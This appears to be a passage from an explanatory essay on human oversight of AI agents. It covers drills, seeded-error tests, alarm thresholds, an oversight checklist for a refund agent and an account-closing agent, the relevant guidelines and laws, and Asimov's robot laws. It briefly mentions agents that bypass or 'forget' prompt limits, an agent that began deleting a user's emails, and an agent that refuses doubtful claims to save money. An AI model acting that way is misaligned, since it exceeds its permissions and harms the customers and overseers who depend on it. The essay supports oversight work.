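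Seeded errors can also show why reviewers miss things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied checks. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they were highly confident that the work met the requirements.

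In one of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. People did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with hidden defects, but they produced test results that could reveal the defect in only 35. They did better in the second round mainly by aiming their checks better rather than checking more often. A specific test for each common mistake, such as comparing the claim date with the extended returns period, would probably help refund reviewers more than a reminder to be careful.

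Alertness may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to spread seeds through the working week instead of planting them all on one day.

### Stop drills, surge tests and manual practice

A stop drill should time each step from the start of a fault to the last wrong action. The company could give a bad policy to a test copy of the agent that uses the real alarms and staff but can't move money. Suppose the alarm goes off after 14 minutes and an employee opens it at 19. The manager who can authorise a stop answers the phone at 31, and the last simulated payment goes out at 33. If a real fault cost $200 a minute, the same response would cost $6,600, including $2,400 for the 12 minutes spent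 reaching the manager. Letting the employee stop the agent would save that $2,400.

The company should also practise switching off the live agent. Doing this for five minutes on a quiet night would delay about 50 claims at most, and the company could then check the processor's records for any payments that got through.

Real emergencies also provide useful timings. In June 2025 a faulty policy change caused a large outage at Google Cloud. Engineers started work within two minutes and identified the cause within ten, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. The "red button" for disabling the faulty part was ready only after about 25 minutes, and the engineers finished applying it within 40. A drill that ended when someone identified the cause would have left out most of the response time.

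Surge tests check whether the controls still work when demand jumps. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out a yearly test for trading firms. Each firm takes its highest message count and highest trading volume from the past six months and runs the test at double those levels, without affecting live trading. Firms also have to test periodically that staff with enough authority can reach each other out of hours.

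A good first test for the refund company would be to double the number of claims, but its reviewers could face a larger surge even if claims didn't increase. If a fault made the agent refer half of its cases instead of 5%, the reviewers would get ten times their usual work. The test therefore has to include them. Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco blackout came from requests that waited too long for a person.

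The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests keeping the option of returning to partly or fully manual work. To keep that option workable, the company could switch the agent off for an hour each month. Five people would handle 150 of the hour's 600 claims, so the exercise would test whether they pick the urgent ones and remember the policy. A few deliberately planted errors would show how accurate they are under pressure.

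### When to raise autonomy and when to lower it

The company should give the agent more freedom over one kind of action at a time. Suppose employees currently approve every claim for damaged goods. In a trial of 600 such claims, they could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and a second person could settle disagreements. If the agent got six or fewer wrong, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be just under 2%. A two-minute approval costs $1 at $30 an hour, and a wrong decision costs $50. Below a 2% error rate, even reviewers who caught every error would cost more than they saved, so the agent could start deciding these claims alone.

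Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much supervision an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the refund agent's volume, that difference in review would require about two more people.

Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that many firms fully reviewed even long-established algorithms again before using them in another market. Firms also began with small pilot trades and examined them closely. A refund agent that has handled clothing claims well should likewise start with a small share of electronics claims.

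Lowering autonomy should be much quicker than raising it, because an unnecessary pause does far less harm than a serious fault. The first reduction should therefore happen automatically, before anyone knows the cause. Under the FCA's trading rules, a system that has repeated a strategy a set number of times shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Slower deterioration needs a different rule. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* gives a service a fixed allowance of failures. Releases continue while the service meets its target, but if it has exceeded its allowance over the past four weeks, the team halts nearly all changes and works on reliability. Google Cloud also describes earlier steps, from an automatic alert to calling in the developers.

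The reduced setting also has to be one that staff can run. Approving every refund claim would keep 20 people busy, so a company with five on duty can't simply fall back on human approval. It could hold most payments while staff deal with urgent claims, or return to the last policy that worked. Its rules might look like this:

| What happens | What changes at once | What restores the earlier setting |
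|---|---|---|
| The audit alarm goes off | Payments pause | One person explains the cause and another agrees that it is safe to restart |
| The company introduces a new policy, model or tool | The new version handles only 5% of claims, and staff check every decision | At most two errors in 60 decisions |
| Reviewers catch under 80% of a month's seeded errors | A second person checks the costliest referrals | A month at 80% or better |
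| The error rate over four weeks passes 1.2% | All changes stop, except fixes | Four weeks at or below 1.2% |
| One error does serious harm | The agent loses permission for that action | A new trial, as if the action had never been automated |

A sound new version that gets 1% of its decisions wrong would pass the 60-decision test about 98% of the time, while a version that gets 10% wrong would fail it about 95% of the time.

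### The checklist

The questions cover automation, then visibility, then intervention. Someone outside the team that built the system should be able to check the evidence for each answer.

| Question | Evidence that counts | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What can the system do, and what would a fault cost? | An inventory of every action, tool and credential, with the exposure on a bad day | Someone finds an action that isn't in the inventory |
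| 2. What does it do at each stage, and what happens if nobody answers? | A written entry for each function | Two employees describe the same function differently |
| 3. What could make many actions go wrong together? | A list of shared policies, models and data feeds, with a test of each one failing | The only figure anyone has is an average error rate |
| 4. How soon would staff notice a fault? | The time from a planted fault to the alarm | Customers usually notice first |
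| 5. Do staff act on alerts? | Alerts per shift, and the share that led to action | Staff mute alerts or close them in batches |
| 6. Can affected people find out why, and object? | Real notices that give the deciding fact, and the time it takes to reach a person | The company corrects a successful appeal without looking for similar cases |
| 7. Can an outsider reconstruct a decision? | An auditor rebuilds ten random decisions, and the log matches an independent record | The agent's own summary is the only explanation |
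| 8. How often is the system wrong? | A random sample, an upper bound, and the auditors' own miss rate | The estimate rests on complaints |
| 9. Do the people or programs that approve actions catch errors? | Their results on seeded errors, including false alarms | They approve nearly everything, and nobody has tested them |
| 10. Do corrections last? | A sample of overrides still in force a month later | The system reverses them overnight |
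| 11. Can whoever is on duty stop every copy safely? | Drill times, including nights, and an account of every half-finished action | A stop needs a manager's permission or the agent's cooperation |
| 12. Which limits work before anyone notices a fault? | Tests that push all copies past each limit together | The system enforces its own limits |
| 13. Can staff cope with a surge, or without the system? | A surge test and an hour of manual work | The queue is still growing when the test ends |
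| 14. Can the company repair everything a fault touched? | Staff trace every case affected by a planted bad record | Only people who complain get a correction |
| 15. What raises autonomy, and what lowers it? | Written thresholds, a named decision-maker and a history of their use | Autonomy has only ever gone up |

### Choosing the refund agent's settings

Normally the agent makes one mistake every ten minutes, which costs $5 a minute or $7,200 a day. Suppose a bad policy update makes 40% of its decisions wrong. The cost rises to $200 a minute, so the company loses $72,000 if staff take six hours to find the fault, but at most $3,000 if they stop it within 15 minutes. The settings should therefore mainly target faults that spread quickly.

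Having people approve every claim would be a poor choice. It would keep 20 people busy and cost $14,400 a day at $30 an hour, twice what the ordinary errors cost. Referring 5% of claims keeps only one person busy. The company puts three reviewers on duty, at $2,160 a day, to cope with uneven demand and handle appeals between referrals.

Suppose the referred claims contain half of the day's 144 errors. If reviewers catch 80% of those, they save about $2,900 a day, comfortably more than their wages. If they catch 60%, they only break even, so the company needs the seeded-error results to know whether this approval gate is worth having.

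Three reviewers can handle 90 claims an hour. If the agent starts referring half of its claims, 300 arrive each hour and the queue grows by 210 an hour. Two or three extra staff wouldn't be enough, so the company limits the queue to 45 claims, about half an hour's work. The surge would reach that limit in about 13 minutes. New referrals would then wait until the next day unless they were urgent, and the person on duty would investigate why the agent was referring so many claims.

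Auditors also check one random decision in 20, whether or not a reviewer has seen it, and judge what the agent originally proposed. That gives them six decisions every 12 minutes. At two minutes each, the checks keep one person busy, so the company has two auditors on duty. With 40% of decisions wrong, the chance of at least one error among six is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. In normal operation it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%, and there are 120 of these 12-minute windows a day. The company could set its alarm in several ways:

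| What triggers the alarm | Chance of catching the bad update, per window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One error in six | 95% | About seven a day |
| Two errors in six | 77% | About one every six days |
| Two errors in six, or one error followed by at least two in ten extra checks | 94% | About one every five days |

If a bad update came once a month, the one-error rule would give about 200 false alarms for each real fault, and staff would soon ignore them. The company chooses the two-step alarm. About seven times a day, a single error prompts the five people on duty to check ten more recent decisions, which takes them four minutes each. These checks take a little over two hours of staff time a day and avoid most of the delay of the two-error rule.

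When the alarm goes off, payments pause automatically. The count restarts with every policy change, so a bad update always starts in a new window. The last audit takes two minutes and pausing takes another minute, so in 77% of cases the payments stop after 15 minutes, at a cost of $3,000. In most of the remaining cases, the extra checks bring the total to 19 minutes and $3,800. If the first window misses the fault and the second catches it immediately, the cost is $5,400.

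These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every error. If they recognised only 60%, the chance of finding two errors in six would fall from 77% to 44%. The auditors therefore need to be tested with seeded errors as much as the reviewers do.

The 12-minute alarm is also poor at catching smaller faults. If 4% of decisions were wrong, two errors in six checks would turn up only about once every nine hours. The company therefore adds a daily count of errors. Auditors normally find about seven in a day's 720 checks, and a count of 16 or more would happen by chance roughly once a year. With 4% of decisions wrong, they would find about 29.

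The two auditors cost $1,440 a day. If each bad update would otherwise cause a six-hour fault, catching bad updates would by itself cover that cost as long as one came at least every 48 days. A company with fewer faults could audit heavily after each change and lightly at other times, although that would give less protection against bad data that arrives without warning.

Before releasing a policy, the company can also run it on the previous day's claims without making any payments. If 40% of the outcomes changed, someone would probably notice. The new policy then decides 5% of live claims for two hours, and staff check all 60 or so decisions. At this stage, the bad update would cost $10 a minute instead of $200.

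Google's 2025 outage shows why the policy, like the code, needs a staged release. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the new code had gone out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout because only a certain policy change could trigger it. That change later spread worldwide within seconds. The refund company's trial should therefore include claims that the new parts of the policy apply to.

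A cap on total payments would catch a policy that pays too much but miss one that wrongly refuses people, because refusals lower the total. The company also sets an alarm on the share of claims refused. When payments pause, messages telling customers the outcome also pause, because taking back a promised refund may be difficult. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's incorrect information about bereavement fares.

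### If the agent closes accounts instead

Suppose the agent checks ten accounts a minute for fraud and proposes closing one in 100, or six an hour. A customer whose account is wrongly closed might lose store credit, pending orders and, if they also sell through the site, their income. The company estimates the average harm at $1,000, knowing that a few cases would be far worse.

Requiring approval for every closure is affordable here. At ten minutes each, six proposals an hour keep one investigator busy, and each decision costs $5. The reviews are worth the money if investigators stop more than 0.5% of proposals as wrong, even before counting the worst cases.

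If a bad policy made the agent propose closing 40% of accounts, it would make 240 proposals an hour. An agent acting alone could close all those accounts before anyone had finished investigating. If closures need approval, the accounts stay open while they await a decision, but the company holds their refunds to limit losses from real fraud. The company also needs a cap on proposals, or hundreds of innocent customers could have their refunds held. A limit of 20 an hour would stop the agent after five minutes, and the agent would almost never reach it by chance.

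| Question | Refund agent | Account-closing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost of a fault | $5 a minute normally, $200 after the bad update | About $1,000 per wrong closure, sometimes far more |
| 2. Degree of automation | Decides 95% of claims; the rest wait for a person | Proposes closures; an investigator decides, and the account stays open meanwhile |
| 3. Shared causes | Policy, model, courier data | Policy, model, fraud signals |
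| 4. Time to notice | Usually about 15 minutes | About five minutes for a flood of proposals |
| 5. Alerts | Two-step audit alarm, plus a daily count | More than 20 proposals in an hour |
| 6. Explanation and appeal | The deciding fact, and a reply from a person within a day | A warning before closure, and an appeal to a different investigator |
| 7. Records | Log matched with the payment processor every night | Also the evidence each investigator saw |
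| 8. Error rate | 720 random audits a day | A second investigator independently repeats one closure in ten; auditors also sample accounts left open |
| 9. Approval | Three reviewers, who must catch 80% of seeded errors | Fraud investigators, tested with innocent accounts that look suspicious |
| 10. Corrections | Software locks each override | The same, so the agent can't propose the same closure again on the same evidence |
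| 11. Stop | The processor rejects payments; claims wait | The account system rejects closures; accounts stay open |
| 12. Automatic limits | Caps on payments and an alarm on refusals | A cap on proposals and on refund holds |
| 13. Surge and manual work | Non-urgent referrals wait after 45; a monthly hour without the agent | The agent stops at its cap; investigators also find cases by hand |
| 14. Repair | Find claims by policy version, then pay or write off | Reopen accounts, restore credit and compensate for lost orders |
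| 15. Changing autonomy | More freedom after trials such as the one for damaged goods | No closures without approval, however good the average |

Appeals matter more for account closures, because reopening an account doesn't bring back the orders a customer missed. GDPR Local's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement* notes that UK law now gives people clearer rights to contest fully automated decisions with significant effects and to have a person review them.

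A good record would not justify removing the approval step. At 144 proposals a day, even a 1% error rate would mean wrongly closing about ten customers' accounts a week, and 300 correct proposals in a row wouldn't prove that the rate was lower.

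## What published guidelines and laws require

Most of the refund company's fifteen questions have counterparts in published guidelines, and some are becoming legal duties. Guidelines written by companies came first and are now mostly of historical interest. In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which gives 18 rules for products such as email programs and voice assistants. They condensed the rules from more than 150 earlier recommendations, and 49 design practitioners tried them on 20 popular products. The rules mainly protect the person using the product, so they offer little to a customer whose claim someone else's agent has refused. Microsoft later built the rules into a toolkit for designers, and its Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022 for its own teams, includes a goal on human oversight.

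OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, in December 2023. The paper proposed seven practices and discussed how to divide responsibility among the model's developer, the company deploying the agent and the user. OpenAI has since published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave but gives much less guidance to companies deploying them.

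The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, is more detailed and more recent. IMDA launched it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

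Engineers can also buy ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), technical specification TS 8200, for 159 Swiss francs. The 2023 draft describes control as passing between a system and an outside controller, which may be a person or another machine. It encourages designers to plan where control can change hands, what resources each handover uses, and what to do if either side is uncertain during the handover.

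Of the five, only the European Union's AI Act has the force of law. *Article 12* covers logs and *Article 14* covers human oversight (both cited from the European Commission's online edition). Both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| Document | Degree of automation | Visibility | Intervention | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | "Scope services when in doubt" | "Make clear why the system did what it did" | "Support efficient correction" | Product designers, voluntarily |
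| OpenAI, 2023 | Check that an agent suits the task, and limit what it can do | Make its activity legible, and monitor it automatically | Require approval for some actions, and keep the ability to shut it down | Developers, deployers and users, voluntarily |
| IMDA, 2026 | Allow "only the minimum tools and data access needed" | Keep logs that nobody can delete | Require approval at "significant checkpoints" | Organisations deploying agents, voluntarily |
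| ISO/IEC, 2024 | Match outside control to the level of automation | "State observability" | "Control transfer process and cost" | Organisations developing or using AI, voluntarily |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" | "Automatic recording of events (logs)" | Let people override outputs and bring the system to "a halt in a safe state" | Providers design it in; deployers supply the people |

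### Where the documents differ

OpenAI and IMDA both start by considering whether an agent suits the job. Article 14 instead requires oversight that matches the autonomy a system already has. A designer who started with Article 14 could therefore add reviewers to an agent that should never have had the power to close accounts.

IMDA gives an example of how to make this choice. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and waits for an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

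The method is sensible, but its results depend on the ratings. Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible. If the agent gave a stranger access to an employee's account, the mistake could go undiscovered for two weeks. Staff could then withdraw the access, but the stranger might already have copied the employee's files.

IMDA's document also deals more directly than the others with reviewers who approve everything. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take, since a low override rate may mean they are approving actions without checking them. But, as with Claude Code's permission prompts, a low rate may also mean that most proposals are sound. Response times are more useful for spotting the worst cases, because someone who takes three seconds to approve an action that needs a two-minute check can't have checked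 it. To find out how many errors a slower reviewer misses, a company still needs to plant known errors.

IMDA also prefers limits enforced by the surrounding system to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". Such limits would have helped the researcher whose agent began deleting emails. IMDA also advises blocking actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, which is suitable for issuing refunds but not for pausing an insulin pump.

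The AI Act is more precise about who is responsible. Providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, must design it so that people can oversee it. *Article 26* requires deployers, who use the system in their work, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

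The Act is less precise about what counts as success. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be "enabled" to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these among the article's key requirements. An inspector can easily check for a stop button, but finding out whether staff interpret outputs correctly takes an experiment. The article sets no standard for how well staff must interpret outputs or how quickly a stop must work. A company could therefore provide training, a manual and an override button and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Green found this weakness in earlier oversight policies.

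Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as live facial recognition, before a deployer acts on it. Police and border work is exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

Article 12 is similarly general. It requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but lists specific contents only for biometric identification. Designers of other systems have to use their own rules to decide which fields to log.

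### What is binding now

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the technical standards and national authorities that companies would need were not ready in time. A few neighbouring duties already apply. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
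|---|---|---|
| Offer human intervention and a way to contest certain fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | The organisation responsible for the decision | Since May 2018 |
| Support staff's understanding of AI (AI Act, Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Since February 2025, in softer terms since July 2026 |
| Design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | Providers | Since August 2026 |
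| Give notice of automated decisions, and an opt-out or human appeal (California) | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | From 1 January 2027 |
| Logs and human oversight for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (AI Act) | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in certain regulated products (AI Act) | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

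Even after those dates, the high-risk duties will not apply to every high-risk system. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never changes its design might never have to meet these duties. An agent that gets a new model every few months is less likely to remain exempt.

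Road vehicles mostly come under their own safety laws, and the EU plans to add similar requirements to those laws. An ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk.

Older kinds of automation may also fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Robodebt's averaging was arithmetic that people had specified in full, so a European version would probably not count as AI, even though the Act lists reclaiming public benefits as a high-risk use.

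The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers any kind of automated decision that uses personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Refusing a $40 refund probably isn't significant enough, but closing the account of someone who earns a living on a site may well be.

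Companies can't necessarily avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee sign off the result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because its staff's involvement was hardly more than symbolic. That December, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

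California's privacy regulator wrote a similar test into its rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about jobs, housing, education, healthcare or financial services. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business must usually let people opt out of the automated process, but for many decisions it can offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer instead. If anyone checked, a business would struggle to show that an employee who approves 300 cases an hour meets this test.

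Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the other 373 broke the law, used no such tool or decided that theirs wasn't covered.

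### Meaningful human control

A symbolic reviewer lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons in the early 2010s and has since spread to cars, surgery and recruitment. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) builds on two conditions proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to properly understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and their own moral responsibility for those effects.

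Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury should move when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Similarly, a refund agent should change its decision when the courier admits losing the parcel, but not when the customer has a different surname.

The two conditions can fail separately. Robodebt's software failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to what people actually earned each fortnight. Several officials understood how averaging worked, and some had legal advice against it, so they had at least some of the knowledge that tracing requires. At Knight Capital, nobody on duty understood what the eighth server was doing.

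People can have meaningful human control over a system even when they aren't operating it, according to Calvert (2025) in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. They don't have to approve each action. An airbag could qualify if it responds properly to crashes and its engineers understand it and take responsibility for it, even though no driver could intervene in time.

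Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. The system needs explicit limits covering both the situations it can technically handle and those in which it may morally operate. People and machine need compatible models of the situation and of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Finally, the machine's actions should be clearly linked to people who know they are responsible for them.

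The third property rules out some common arrangements. In one of their scenarios, a car can complete whole trips unaided, but the driver must stay alert and take over on request. If the request comes two seconds before a crash, the driver is formally responsible for a crash they could hardly have prevented. The refund company would do much the same if it blamed a reviewer who sees 5% of claims for errors in the other 95%.

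A designer can test part of the tracking condition. The company could take 300 past claims and make two altered copies of each, one with a change that should reverse the decision and one with a change that should not affect it. If the agent got all 600 right, its error rate on each kind of change would probably be below 1%. But the test only covers reasons the designers thought to include, and it can't determine whose reasons should count. For example, an agent that refuses every doubtful claim would respond fully to the company's wish to save money.

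For tracing, the company could ask the person named as responsible to predict the agent's decisions in 20 unfamiliar cases, explain them, and then change a rule to see whether they have the power to do so. Someone who predicts no better than chance doesn't understand the system well enough to answer for it. A good score is weaker evidence, because a person can understand how an agent behaves without understanding how its mistakes affect people. Calvert describes an earlier attempt to score tracing in automated driving by estimating how far each person involved could exert meaningful control. Such a score could help a designer compare two versions of a system, but it doesn't establish that anyone deserves blame when something goes wrong.

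Calvert also found that researchers' interpretations were diverging and that practical guidelines were still lacking. A company that claims meaningful human control should therefore name the tests behind the claim. One approach in the review, by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, is easier to apply. It uses if-then rules to set the human control a weapon needs according to what it is doing, where and how. For refunds, a rule might be "If the claim is over $1,000 and the courier's data is more than an hour old, an employee decides."

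### Whether checklists change what happens

All these documents are based on the assumption that people who follow a list of good practices will build safer systems. The best evidence on this comes from surgery. For *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared 3,733 operations beforehand with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

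David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found much smaller changes in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted checklists with a similar number in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

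The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. That range rules out anything like the near-halving in the 2009 study, but Ontario's patients faced less risk to begin with, so there was less to gain. Neither study randomly assigned the checklist, and staff in the 2009 study knew that researchers were watching, which may have improved their work in other ways.

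The way hospitals introduced the checklist may explain much of the difference. Ontario had made public reporting of its use mandatory, and hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but a ticked form can't show whether the team stopped to talk. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many teams had not really used the checklist. Even in the 2009 study, only 57% of patients received all six safety measures that researchers tracked, up from 34%.

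Two later studies support the view that real use matters. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Haynes and colleagues (2017) studied 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary programme to put the checklist into practice. The death rate after surgery at these hospitals fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals didn't improve. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better run anyway, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the checklist.

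The evidence on AI ethics is weaker, because researchers have mostly studied what practitioners think or decide, not what happens to the public. Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. Fairness work at these companies often depended on individuals who pushed for it in their own time with little support. Participants thought a checklist could give such people a formal reason to raise concerns, but worried that teams under pressure to release a product would treat it as a formality. The study did not test whether the checklist made any product fairer.

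Simply giving people principles seems to do little. Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Participants told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, made decisions that did not differ noticeably from those of the others. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a code of ethics is different from a checklist, but the result gives companies little reason to expect much from circulating a list of principles.

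Unlike many such lists, the surgical checklist is used at a set time and has answers that others can check. For example, before the first cut, the team asks aloud whether the patient has received antibiotics within the last hour. Someone can still give the drug at that point, and anyone in the room can see whether the answer is true. With a question like "Have you considered fairness?", people can answer yes at any time, and nobody can check whether they are right.

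The same difference applies to legal compliance. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. For the refund company, "In last month's night drill, the last simulated payment went out 33 minutes after the fault began" is more useful than "We have a stop procedure" because it gives someone a reason to fix the delay.

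A company with one product can't run a trial like Norway's, but it can track what its checklist changes. A checklist of 15 questions, answered every quarter, produces 60 answers a year. If the company has never delayed a release, removed a permission or made a repair because of one of those answers, the system may be in excellent shape, or people may be copying last quarter's answers. To find out, the company can disconnect an alarm in the test copy before the next review and see whether anyone notices.

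## How these checklists compare with older robot rules

The best-known rules for machines come from fiction and are much older than any of these checklists. Isaac Asimov set out the Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", a short story published in 1942:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
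3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The laws are ranked. Avoiding harm to people outranks obedience, so a robot must refuse an order to push someone off a roof. Obedience outranks self-protection, so a robot must enter a burning building if ordered to. In a later novel, Asimov added a Zeroth Law that outranks all three, under which a robot must not harm humanity or let humanity come to harm by failing to act.

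### How the laws fail in Asimov's stories

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. Under a strict ranking of the laws, Speedy would go to the selenium pool despite the danger to itself there, but in the story each law also has a strength. The men gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law because this model was so expensive. The danger grows as Speedy gets closer, so at a certain distance the two laws balance, and Speedy runs in circles around the pool. The men realise something is wrong only because the robot is hours late. One of them ends the deadlock by deliberately walking into danger, which triggers the First Law.

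"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about robots without the "by failing to act" part of the First Law. A research station uses them because ordinary robots kept dragging staff away from radiation that was harmless in small doses. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, sees that such a robot could drop a weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective works out how robots could poison someone without breaking any of their laws. One robot adds a liquid to a drink without knowing what it is, and another serves the drink without knowing that anything was added. The First Law covers only harm that a robot knows about, and neither robot knows that the drink is poisoned. Inspecting either robot would reveal no fault, just as testing one of the Amazon pricing programs alone would have revealed none.

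In *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot following the Zeroth Law lets a plan go ahead that will slowly make Earth radioactive, because it expects this to push people to settle the galaxy. It can't be sure that humanity will benefit, and the conflict destroys the robot. A rule about humanity as a whole may require a forecast that nobody can check for centuries.

### From rules for robots to rules for their makers

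In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three "laws of responsible robotics" as an alternative. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot".

Murphy and Woods's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. For example, it might ignore a hacker, and ask someone who gives an order beyond their authority to have a superior confirm it. The third law requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and keeps to the other two laws. Murphy and Woods pointed out that robots of the time often had no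 set behaviour for losing their radio signal, although everyone knew that signals would sometimes fail. They also wanted robots to carry recorders like the black boxes in aircraft.

A British group convened by two research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), drafted five principles in 2010. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted them with the original commentary:

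- Designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- People, not robots, are responsible. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and people should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
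- Anyone should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

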